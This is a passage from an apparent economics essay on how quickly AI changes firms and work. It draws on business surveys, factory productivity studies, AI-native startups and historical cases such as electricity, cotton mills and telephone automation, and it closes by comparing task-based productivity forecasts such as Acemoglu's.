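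Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped workers with their existing tasks. Among those that had replaced some tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted responded, and firms interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, in which case the survey would overstate how much AI had replaced tasks.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that, in the supplement, firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to have reduced employment because of AI. Once the researchers accounted for this, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to have cut jobs. This fits the idea that giving workers an AI tool changes little about who does what, while building AI into a department changes more. However, firms that already planned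 to cut jobs might also have looked for more ways to use AI.

Such cuts are rare. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months, and Tabarrok (2026) compared the answers in *AI and Employment*. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, although far more firms were using AI.

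Job roles may change before employment does. In a British survey described by IT Brief UK, 95 percent of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, but fewer, 86 percent, said job roles were the same. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, also judges that AI has so far had relatively little transformative effect at most firms using it.

Records of conversations with AI show what people do with it in more detail than any survey. Anthropic studied a sample from 2 million conversations with its Claude models and found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Such records can show that someone asked for a draft contract, but not whether a lawyer still reviews it or whether the company has stopped paying an outside firm to write it.

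### What happened at American factories

The best evidence on what happens after a firm adopts AI comes from an older generation of the technology. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to study manufacturers using data from 2017 and 2021. The factories used AI to inspect products by camera, predict machine failures, schedule production or forecast sales. About 23 percent of plants used some form of this AI in 2021, before ChatGPT or today's agents existed.

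Plants that used more AI were less productive than otherwise similar plants. McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's uses of AI into an index and measured the effect of raising it by one standard deviation. The size of the loss depended very much on the comparison:

| Comparison | Change in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
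| Marginal adopters in 2021 | −44% |

#### Why the 44 percent loss applies to few plants

A plant's managers choose whether to use AI, so simply comparing plants that use it with plants that don't can mislead. For example, well-run plants may adopt AI first, which would hide some of the losses. The researchers therefore looked for something that affected whether a plant used AI but did not otherwise affect its productivity. They used managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, comparing plants that named a lack of AI expertise with plants that did not.

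The estimate comes entirely from plants that adopt AI because someone there already understands it, and otherwise would not. These marginal adopters made up about 3 percent of the sample. Plants whose decision doesn't depend on expertise have no effect on the result. For example, a large car-parts maker might gain so much from AI that it would hire experts if it had none, while a small workshop might have no use for AI even if its manager were an expert.

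Marginal adopters had two disadvantages that could explain their losses. They were 60 percent less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalized, so they probably had less data for the AI to learn from. They were also less likely to share a site with their company's headquarters, where managers could have helped. A plant that was eager for AI and well prepared might have lost nothing.

The calculation also magnifies small differences. In simplified form, it is

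effect of AI = difference in log productivity ÷ difference in AI use

Plants that did not report a lack of expertise scored only 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index than plants that did. The published estimate of −0.587 in log productivity, a loss of 44 percent, is for a full standard deviation. It therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 5 percent between the plants being compared (−0.587 × 0.083 ≈ −0.049). Scaling that difference up to a full standard deviation multiplies it, and any error in it, by 12. If managers with AI expertise ran slightly less productive plants for some unrelated reason, the estimated loss would be much too large.

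To check for this, the researchers looked at plants where expertise did not increase AI use, such as shops that make custom parts in small batches. If expertise affected productivity only through AI, it should have made no difference to productivity at these plants, and the researchers found no clear difference. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error was wide enough to include a difference as large as the one in the full sample.

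The smaller estimates, which are a better guide to typical plants, also show losses. Marginal adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer workers, which suggests real disruption. These plants seem to have lost actual output while they adjusted, so the dip was more than the measurement error in Brynjolfsson's J-curve.

#### Later growth and older plants

Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster than others. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use had 0.8 percent more employment growth over the four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. Sales and output per worker also grew slightly faster. These figures cover only the survivors, so they may overstate the benefit of adopting AI. The researchers could not tell how long the gains took to outweigh the early losses.

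Among marginal adopters, plants at least 25 years old had an estimated productivity loss of 68 percent, while younger plants had no clear loss. The older plants had also dropped management practices that used to work. They were less likely to review performance figures with ordinary workers or to make sure that workers knew the production targets. Those routines had let workers notice and report problems. Managers who installed software to predict breakdowns may have thought they no longer needed those reviews.

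McElheran and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by combining the decline in management practices with earlier evidence on how such practices affect productivity, partly from an experiment in Indian factories. The lost practices alone would have reduced productivity by about 32 percent, roughly half of the 68 percent loss. That share depends on the method, because the losses compound. If a plant loses 32 percent of its productivity and then half of what remains, it has lost about 66 percent in all, and the second loss accounts for only 34 points of that even though it was a 50 percent cut. On a logarithmic scale, which avoids this problem, the lost practices explain about a third of the decline in productivity.

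Either way, reorganizing made these older plants less productive, at least at first. A new technology can displace an arrangement whose value nobody had recognized. The same could happen in an office that uses AI to summarize its meetings and then stops holding them.

How well these results apply to current AI is uncertain. A worker can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a camera system for inspecting parts needs data, installation and changes to the production line. The early losses from a chatbot should therefore be smaller. AI agents that take over whole processes may be closer to the factory systems, because a firm has to decide which human checks and conversations to keep.

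### Management and adoption

Well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a British survey that scored firms in 2020 on how they set targets, tracked performance, solved problems and handled staff. Firms with higher scores were more likely to be using AI in 2023, even after the researchers accounted for productivity, size, industry, age and region. The link was stronger for AI than for other technologies such as cloud computing and robots. Firms that were good at setting targets, and firms that did not centralize product development, were especially likely to use AI.

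The management scores were recorded three years before AI use was measured, so the use of AI in 2023 cannot have produced them. Something else, such as an ambitious owner, could still have led to both good management and AI use. Only 8.6 percent of the firms used AI in their processes, compared with 75 percent that used cloud computing, and half said AI was not applicable to their business. Many of them would probably answer differently today.

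Together with the factory results, this suggests that management affects who adopts AI as well as what they get from it. It also makes surveys of AI users harder to interpret, because if well-managed firms adopt first, their results will look better than those of later adopters. The American factories show that adoption can also weaken good management, so a firm that scored well in 2020 may not stay well managed.

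### Startups built around AI

New firms have no old practices to replace, so they may show what organizations look like when people design them around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms*, by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, compares AI-native startups, those built around what AI can do, with other startups of the same age in the same industry. The sample consists of startups from the accelerator Y Combinator and other American startups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

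| Feature | AI-native startups, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% smaller |
| Engineers, as a share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers, as a share of staff | about 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers, as a share of staff | about 15% lower |
| Hierarchy | flatter by half a level of seniority |
| Valuation | comparable |

The differences in shares are relative, so if managers made up 20 percent of the staff at an ordinary startup, a share 15 percent lower would be 17 percent. The AI-native startup is also smaller, which reduces the number of managers further. An ordinary startup with 40 employees would have 8 managers, while an AI-native one with 30 would have about 5.

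This is the clearest sign of reorganization in the business data, because the makeup of the staff differs as well as its size. If AI only made everybody faster, a startup could employ fewer people in the same proportions. Kim and Koning argue that AI changes how people work inside these firms, but that much of the difference comes from building AI into the product. For example, a startup that sells contract-drafting software needs fewer lawyers than one that sells contracts written by its staff. Selling such software could affect the customers' organizations as well as the startup's own.

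Selection is the main problem with the comparison. Founders chose whether to build around AI, and those who did may have been engineers who prefer small teams and dislike managing people. They might have built similar companies without AI. Investors may also have been willing to fund a very small team only if it worked on AI. Comparing firms of the same age and industry does not remove these differences. The ten-week accelerator experiment, which assigned firms at random, found no change in demand for labor.

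Valuations are an imperfect measure of success. A firm with the same valuation as another but 25 percent fewer employees is worth a third more per employee. But investors value a startup by what they expect it to earn, and in these years many were eager to own AI companies, so the figure could partly reflect their enthusiasm. A small staff can also be misleading if the firm pays other companies, including those that run the AI models, for work its own employees would otherwise do.

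We can't tell from Kim and Koning's data whether AI-native firms will stay small and flat as they grow, or whether they are taking customers from established companies. Following the same firms for several more years would help answer both questions. Data on older firms that rebuild themselves around AI would also help, because those firms have records from before the change.

### A conference that changed its rules

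The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already responded to AI with new rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee that selects papers said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. By November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, up from roughly 800 in earlier years.

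At first this was amplification, since researchers were producing the same kind of paper faster. But reviewers' time did not grow with the number of papers. A paper also became weaker evidence that its authors understood the subject, because writing one used to require that understanding. The new rules address both problems. The limit restricts how many papers each person can submit, the public list puts authors' reputations at risk if they submit careless work, and the video gives authors a way to show the understanding that the paper no longer demonstrates. The increase in papers had made the old system work badly, so the organizers changed it for everyone at once. Individual authors would have had little reason to submit fewer papers or make a video on their own.

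The committee had to set the rules before authors submitted, so the doubling cannot have caused them. The committee was responding to the effects AI was already having on papers, and submissions doubled despite the limit. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as growth in the field or authors sending work they would once have kept for another conference.

The change is also small so far. The rules are experimental and apply to one edition of one conference, in a field where AI has become unusually capable. Researchers still write papers, and a committee still decides which to accept. Theoretical computer scientists can change their rules more easily than a hospital or a court can, because a mistake harms few people and the committee needs no outside permission. Similar rules at conferences in fields where AI is less capable would be stronger evidence, as would a committee that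 kept the videos after submissions stopped rising.

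## Whether AI will follow electricity's timetable

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, and the large rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s. If AI takes the same 40 years, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a similar rise would come in the 2060s. That forecast is sound only if whatever delayed electricity will also delay AI. Factory owners waited because their old equipment still worked, good layouts took time to find, and cheap power came late. In other industries, managers also had to change many connected jobs at once, or satisfy regulators and customers.

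### Equipment that still works

Working steam-powered factories slowed the adoption of electricity, but old equipment is a much smaller obstacle for AI. Most office workers can use AI on the computer and internet connection they already have, and a supplier can improve its model overnight without any customer replacing a machine.

Old software can still delay change, as old factories did. An insurer, for example, may have spent 20 years adding special cases to the program that handles its claims. The program costs little to run, and a replacement would have to reproduce all those cases and pass tests before anyone could rely on it, so the insurer may be right to keep the old program for years. AI can write and test code, which makes the replacement cheaper, so this obstacle should shrink as AI improves. It will shrink less in factories and warehouses, where a new arrangement may need cameras,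 robots or a different building.

### Learning to run a cotton mill

French cotton spinners had the machines they needed decades before they knew how to organize a mill. People had spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors built machines that spun many threads at once. The machines needed water power and close supervision, so spinning moved into mills.

French workshops were making the machines by 1806, but nobody had a standard plan for the building. An owner had to decide how wide to make the floors, how to carry power to every machine and how to keep vibration from shaking the walls apart. Paying a fixed amount per piece, as home spinners had been paid, also made little sense once the speed of the whole production line determined each worker's output.

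*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares government surveys of French cotton mills from 1806 and about 1840. It makes the same comparison for ironworks, starting from an 1811 survey, and for paper mills, starting from a 1794 survey. Those two industries also got new machines, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the machines into them.

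| | Cotton mills | Ironworks | Paper mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per worker | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| Where output per worker rose most | Among the least productive | Fairly evenly | Fairly evenly |
| Plants that survived to about 1840 | 5% | 38% | 12% |

In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2, because the worst mills had closed and better ones had replaced them. In 1806, mills less than about three years old were 58 percent more productive than the rest, and differences in machinery did not explain the gap. If the hard part had been learning to use the machines, the older mills should have done better. Floor plans also suggest that owners were experimenting with the buildings. Mills from before 1820 ranged up to seven floors, while later owners mostly settled on about three.

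The floor plans cover only 59 mills, which were probably larger than average, and two surveys 34 years apart can't show when owners finished learning. But the survival rate gives an idea of the pace. If mills closed at a steady rate, about 8 percent of those remaining closed each year, and half were gone in about eight years.

Firms that use AI face a similar search, but they usually lose much less when an attempt fails. The researchers who ran the startup experiment called this search the mapping problem. A mill owner who chose a bad layout was stuck with the building, while a software company can try a new process and drop it the same day. Good ideas also spread faster now. In 1806, mills near a very productive mill were more productive themselves, probably because owners hired the same engineers and copied what they could see. Today a firm can sell its method worldwide as software.

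Other results, such as whether customers renew a yearly contract, will take as long to learn as before. Cheap experiments therefore shorten the search most where people quickly find out whether something worked.

The cotton industry improved largely because new mills replaced old ones, which supports the view that new firms will lead in using AI. A startup has no departments to rearrange and doesn't need to build a mill, but it lacks the customers, licenses and reputation of an established firm. It can probably displace older companies quickly in software, where customers can switch easily, and much more slowly in hospital care.

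### Replacing telephone operators

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took so long, even though AT&T had plenty of money, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching for years.

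Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and almost everything else in the business had developed around their work. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T assigned letters to the numbers so that callers could spell the start of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges, get regulators to approve new prices and teach the public to dial, partly through announcements before films.

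Feigenbaum and Gross built a model to show how such connections can block a useful machine. Take an activity with two tasks, such as connecting a call and billing for it. In simplified form, its cost is

$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,m - \beta s$

where $m$ is the number of tasks that machines do. $s$ is 1 if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic, and 0 if they don't. Each machine saves $\alpha/2$, and having methods that match saves $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 if people do both tasks and 0.90 if a machine connects the call while people still do the billing. It costs 0.65 if machines do both. The first machine saves 0.10 on its own task but raises the total cost, so a company that tests it alone will reject it. Changing both tasks would cut the cost by almost a quarter, before the expense of installing the machines.

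But the 89 years from Strowger's invention to the last manual exchange make this obstacle look larger than it was. In AT&T's early trials, the machines were no better than operators and saved little, so the technology needed more work. Dial service spread fairly quickly once AT&T began to install it, reaching 32 percent of the network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

Most of the remaining delay came from small towns, where machines saved less. Operators' work became far more complicated as a city grew, because a network with $n$ subscribers has $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of places outside the top 500. American regulation was probably not the main cause of the delay, because Britain and Australia, which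 had state-run telephone services, took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

Tasks depend on one another with AI at least as much as they did with telephones, and software does not remove that dependence. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell at some hospitals, but only after several years. Hospitals in places with few health technology specialists still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit. Slow construction cannot explain the delay, because the hospitals had bought software.

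Unlike Strowger's machine, AI can adapt to what is already there. An agent can read a scanned form, fill in fields in an old program and email the next department, much as an employee would. In the model this makes $\beta$ smaller, so a firm can automate one task and leave the others alone. AI should therefore spread faster than automatic switching did. But a firm that can add AI without changing its forms and departments has less reason to change them, which could delay reorganization.

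### Infrastructure and price

Factories needed power stations and transmission lines before they could buy cheap electricity. AI reaches its users over existing networks, and data on many technologies suggest that this makes a large difference to how fast a technology spreads.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach countries around the world. Their adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so it ends well before most people there use it. Records rarely show the year of arrival, and Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew afterward. Leaving out adjustments for national income, the method fits the curve

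$\log y_t = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - T)$

where $y_t$ is the amount of the technology in use in year $t$ and $T$ is the year it arrived. The last term adds $c/(t-T)$ to yearly growth, which is $c/5$ five years after arrival but only $c/50$ after 50 years. A country where use is still growing unusually fast therefore probably got the technology recently.

The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published. For technologies invented ten years later, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and this acceleration began long before the digital revolution. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent ones. The last column below shows the lag that the paper's overall trend implies for a technology invented in the year shown.

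| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Lag implied by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 18 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 13 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 10 |

Digital technologies arrived quickly, while solar power and electric cars, which need a lot of new equipment, were slow. AI clearly belongs with the digital technologies in this respect. The exact numbers are less reliable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973, although people drove electric cars before 1900. For 4G, they counted people who lived within reach of a signal, whether or not they used it. Comin and Hobijn also discarded almost a third of their estimates because these implied that a technology had arrived more than ten years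 before its invention.

Infrastructure could still hold AI back later. An agent that works for hours needs far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question. If firms want to run large numbers of agents, they may have to wait for data centers and power stations to be built, as small manufacturers once waited for a reliable utility.

### Checking, rules and responsibility

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that computers mostly avoided. A spreadsheet could pass on somebody's bad data, but it did not make up arithmetic. AI can write a convincing legal argument that cites cases that do not exist. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed a motion with fabricated citations of this kind, and the opposing lawyers were the ones who noticed. Frey calls the cost of preventing such mistakes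 the "verification tax":

time saved = time saved on producing the work − time spent checking it

Suppose a contract takes a lawyer five hours to write. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour on the draft and three hours checking it, which saves one hour. A better model that produced the draft instantly would save only two hours in total. The lawyer can save more only by checking less, which requires good reason to trust the draft.

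Frey supports the argument with two studies. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent in customer support, where answers are easy to judge, while AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower on their own complex projects. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the second result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The difference between easily checked work and work that is hard to check is more likely to last, although software can take over some of the checking. A program can look up whether a case exists, but it is harder to establish that the case supports the lawyer's argument.

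Frey expects courts, insurers and regulators to adapt more slowly than AI companies release models. But these institutions can sometimes act quickly. A judge can introduce a rule without waiting for other courts, and one federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. That rule, however, preserves the research, which is the slow part of the work. Regulation can also speed up a technology's adoption, as it sometimes did at AT&T, which could justify higher prices by pointing to its spending on automatic equipment.

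An essay on a personal blog, *The Future Has Already Happened*, makes a broader version of Frey's point. People want someone to answer for a decision that goes wrong, and they can't easily trust a system whose reasoning is too advanced for them to check. On this view, better AI could increase the demand for human oversight. The essay concedes that the argument would weaken if people could reliably check AI's reasoning, a condition researchers can measure.

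### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that better AI methods first have to become useful products, and that people and organizations then need time to adopt these and change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the essay, Narayanan sums up what will happen to labor as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same" and expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

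*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply in a personal newsletter, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, though it doesn't show that later change will be fast. Electricity also did little for factory productivity for decades before the surge of the 1920s, so we can't infer the speed of later change from a slow start.

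*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the criticism further. It points out that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power. If machines now replace mental work too, even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison. This matters for the timetable because AI agents could do some of the redesigning themselves. In the historical cases, people did all of it, with engineers working out how to lay out a mill and AT&T's staff how to put exchange names on a dial.

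OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks unaided give some idea of what is possible, but few workplaces are as well suited to using agents. OpenAI's researchers know the models better than almost anyone, do most of their work on computers, and can try a new procedure without asking a regulator. They also choose which tasks to give the agents, so a change in the success rate may partly reflect a change in the tasks.

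A redesign consists of many tasks that build on one another. Suppose it takes five tasks and agents succeed at each task half the time. They will finish all five without help about 3 percent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If they succeeded at each task 90 percent of the time, the figure would be 59 percent. If a person corrects each failure before the next task starts, even the less reliable agents could save a great deal of work, but that person has to be present and understand the redesign.

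People who expect slow change can reply that much of the delay has nothing to do with thinking. A hospital might take 24 months to move routine appointments into patients' homes, for example, with ten months spent designing the process and building the software, and 14 spent running a trial and getting doctors and insurers to agree. If agents cut the first part by 90 percent, the project would still take 15 months. Even perfect agents could not bring it below 14 months unless they also shortened the trial or the negotiations.

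The critics can again reasonably reply that nobody has to persuade the old organization if a new one can take its patients, but the strength of this reply depends on the industry. A new clinic, for example, still needs a license and insurers that agree to pay it. AI will probably greatly shorten the technical part of most redesigns, and the total time will then depend mainly on how many people have to agree and how long a fair trial takes.

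### Fast adoption and slow reorganization

People who disagree about how quickly AI will bring change are often talking about different events. An employee can start using AI in minutes, but an industry has reorganized only when companies built around AI serve most of its customers.

The internet went through these stages at different speeds, which a count of internet connections alone would not have shown. Agrawal and colleagues revisit a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Simple uses such as email and web browsing were somewhat more common in small towns and rural areas, where cheap communication with distant businesses was worth more. Advanced uses, such as software that ran a company's internal processes, were more common in big cities, where firms could find people skilled enough to adapt it.

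Countries also differ in how heavily they use a technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues estimate that the internet reached the average country in six years, but that developing countries that had it used it only about 44 percent as intensively as advanced economies. Even heavy use does not necessarily lead to reorganization. Most American office workers had home internet by the 2010s and still commuted until the pandemic.

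AI already fits this pattern. Almost a quarter of American businesses used it by October 2026, and most of those that described their use said it only helped workers with their existing tasks. These figures don't show how long reorganization will take. Quick adoption gives more people a chance to find a better way of organizing work, but it can also leave them content with the current one.

### How many years?

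A forecaster might still want a number. The trend in Fink and colleagues' data can supply one:

$\ln(\text{lag}) = 4.35 - 0.0111 \times (\text{year of invention} - 1820)$

For a technology invented in 2022, this formula gives a lag of about eight years. But it gives 18 years for solar power, which took 56, and ten for 4G, which took two. The year of invention explains less than half of the variation in lags. Fink and colleagues also fitted the trend separately for advanced and developing economies. Their results imply that a technology from 2022 would take ten years to reach advanced economies and eight to reach developing ones. That is very unlikely, since advanced economies have nearly always been first, and it suggests that the trend can't be extended as far as 2022.

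The starting date is also a matter of choice. Researchers built artificial neural networks in the 1950s, so a lag of eight years from 2022 could also be counted as more than 70 years from the invention. And the formula predicts when AI arrives in a country, which has already happened in most places.

The historical cases are more relevant because they are about reorganization. But a single case can give very different timetables depending on the milestone. AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years after Strowger's invention, had converted most of its network after about 50 years and finished after 89. In Britain's cotton industry, roughly 60 years passed between the inventions and the point, around 1830, when mill owners had settled on a standard design. Electricity took about 40 years to produce its surge in factory productivity.

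Taking 40, 50 and 60 years as the three results gives an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If these were random draws from a bell curve, the usual formula for predicting the next draw from three earlier ones would be

$50 \pm 4.30 \times 10 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}$

The multiplier is large, 4.30, because three cases provide little information about the spread. The resulting 95 percent range runs from about zero to 100 years, which includes almost every serious forecast about AI.

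Even this range is a weak guide, because historians did not choose the cases at random. They studied electricity and the telephone partly because the delays were puzzling. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics as important technologies that spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. Including these would shorten the average delay, but the average would then mostly measure adoption without reorganization.

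The cases are more useful for predicting where change will be slow. AI should reorganize work soonest where a few people control the whole process, can undo mistakes easily and can check the results within days, as in a small software company. It should take much longer in a hospital or a court, where many people have to agree and an error may stay hidden for years, so an average timetable would be inaccurate for both kinds of workplace.

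## How each pattern changes forecasts of AI's effects

Economists usually estimate the size of AI's effects by assuming that work stays organized as it is now and adding up the savings. Their estimates are therefore forecasts of amplification.

### Adding up the savings

The forecaster lists the tasks people do now, estimates how many of them AI will make cheaper, and multiplies:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

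The best-known example is an estimate the economist Daron Acemoglu first released in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses a result called Hulten's theorem to justify multiplying a task's share of the economy by the percentage fall in its cost. If a task makes up 5 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.5 percent.

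Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of the American economy's tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Two experiments, one in professional writing and one in customer support, suggested that AI would save about 27 percent of the labor cost. Since tasks also require equipment, this came to 14.4 percent of the total cost. The predicted gain in total factor productivity (TFP) was therefore

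0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66 percent over ten years, less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

One strength of the method is that anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it. The 23 percent came from research on computer vision, and the experiments tested early chatbots, so these inputs are probably too low for today's AI agents. If AI could help with 40 percent of tasks, using it were profitable for half of those, and the average saving were 30 percent of total cost, the gain would be 6 percent over ten years, about nine times Acemoglu's figure. That would still be a forecast of amplification, because the calculation doesn't include any reorganization.

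Later estimates differ for much the same reason. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from lists of tasks but predicted that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The OECD expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model predicted that AI would make output only 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

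Forecasters can reasonably leave out reorganization when the change is small. If a firm already arranges its work in the cheapest way, it has little reason to rearrange it when a task becomes slightly cheaper. This reasoning doesn't hold if the change is large, or if the technology permits an arrangement that was previously impossible at any price.

The method also leaves out tasks that nobody does yet. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels, such as faster research. It suggests that even a modest change in how scientists do research could double productivity growth. This is much less certain than savings on existing tasks, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it will contribute nothing.

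### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey of expectations so far, between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy based on their own beliefs about AI, then assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

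| Median forecast of yearly economic growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth to stay well within the historical range, but by 2050 the economy would be 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline to AI.

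Economists often justified their modest forecasts by pointing to the long delays with electricity and computers. But someone who expects AI to take as long as electricity would put the surge in the 2060s, after the last date in the survey. Someone who forecasts 2.5 percent growth in the late 2040s could therefore expect AI to have little effect, or to have a very large effect later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, people with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs, which a list of current tasks would not include.

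The respondents disagreed much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. A forecaster who knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2030 would still have to work out most of its economic effects. Those effects probably depend in large part on how far people reorganize around AI, though the survey did not ask about this directly.

Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts contacted completed the survey, so the results may not represent either profession. AI has advanced quickly since February 2026, so the economists' 14 percent probability for the rapid scenario may already be out of date. Their forecasts of what would follow from rapid progress should stay useful longer, because they do not depend on how likely rapid progress is.

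### The same method in 1900

Suppose a factory owner in 1900 had asked for a forecast of this kind about electricity. Driving the machinery made up roughly 5 to 10 percent of production costs, judging by Devine's figures. If electricity halved that cost, the owner could expect to save between

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent and 0.10 × 0.5 = 5 percent

of total costs. Factories that had already installed motors often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

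The forecaster's error was smaller than those numbers suggest, because a factory that makes 20 percent more shirts also needs 20 percent more cloth. If materials were half the total cost, producing 20 to 30 percent more would lower the other costs per shirt by 17 to 23 percent, and the total cost per shirt by about 8 to 12 percent. The forecast would still have been too low by a factor of about two to five, if the reports were accurate.

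Electricity caused only part of the 72 percent rise in output per hour in American manufacturing between 1919 and 1929. If it accounted for a quarter of the growth, it raised output per hour by about 14.5 percent (1.72^0.25 ≈ 1.145). The comparison is rough because output per hour and total cost are different measures, but it also suggests that the forecast was too low.

The forecaster's mistake was to look for electricity's benefits only in lower power costs. Much of the gain came from moving materials more easily, lifting heavy pieces by crane and keeping the other machines running when one broke down. A careful forecaster could have considered these activities too, but nobody could have estimated the saving on lifting without first imagining a factory with no overhead belts blocking the cranes.

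In 1900, the best evidence of electricity's eventual effects came from the few factories that had already changed their layout. Startups built around AI may now provide similar evidence of AI's effects.

### Predictions about the telephone

Forecasters who try to imagine new arrangements can still go wrong in other ways. In a 1983 study, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined 186 predictions about the telephone made over 65 years. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which applied his method to predictions about the internet, reports his main finding that the best forecasters had considered the technology and the market together.

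Most early telephones linked just two places. In an 1878 letter to investors, Alexander Graham Bell predicted a new arrangement and explained how it would work and who would use it. He imagined wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which would connect any two of them on request.

People who compared the telephone with existing services often underestimated it. Also in 1878, William Preece of the British Post Office thought Americans needed telephones more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys (quoted by Elon University). His judgment was reasonable for delivering messages, but he overlooked the conversations people would have once they no longer had to send a boy and wait for him to come back.

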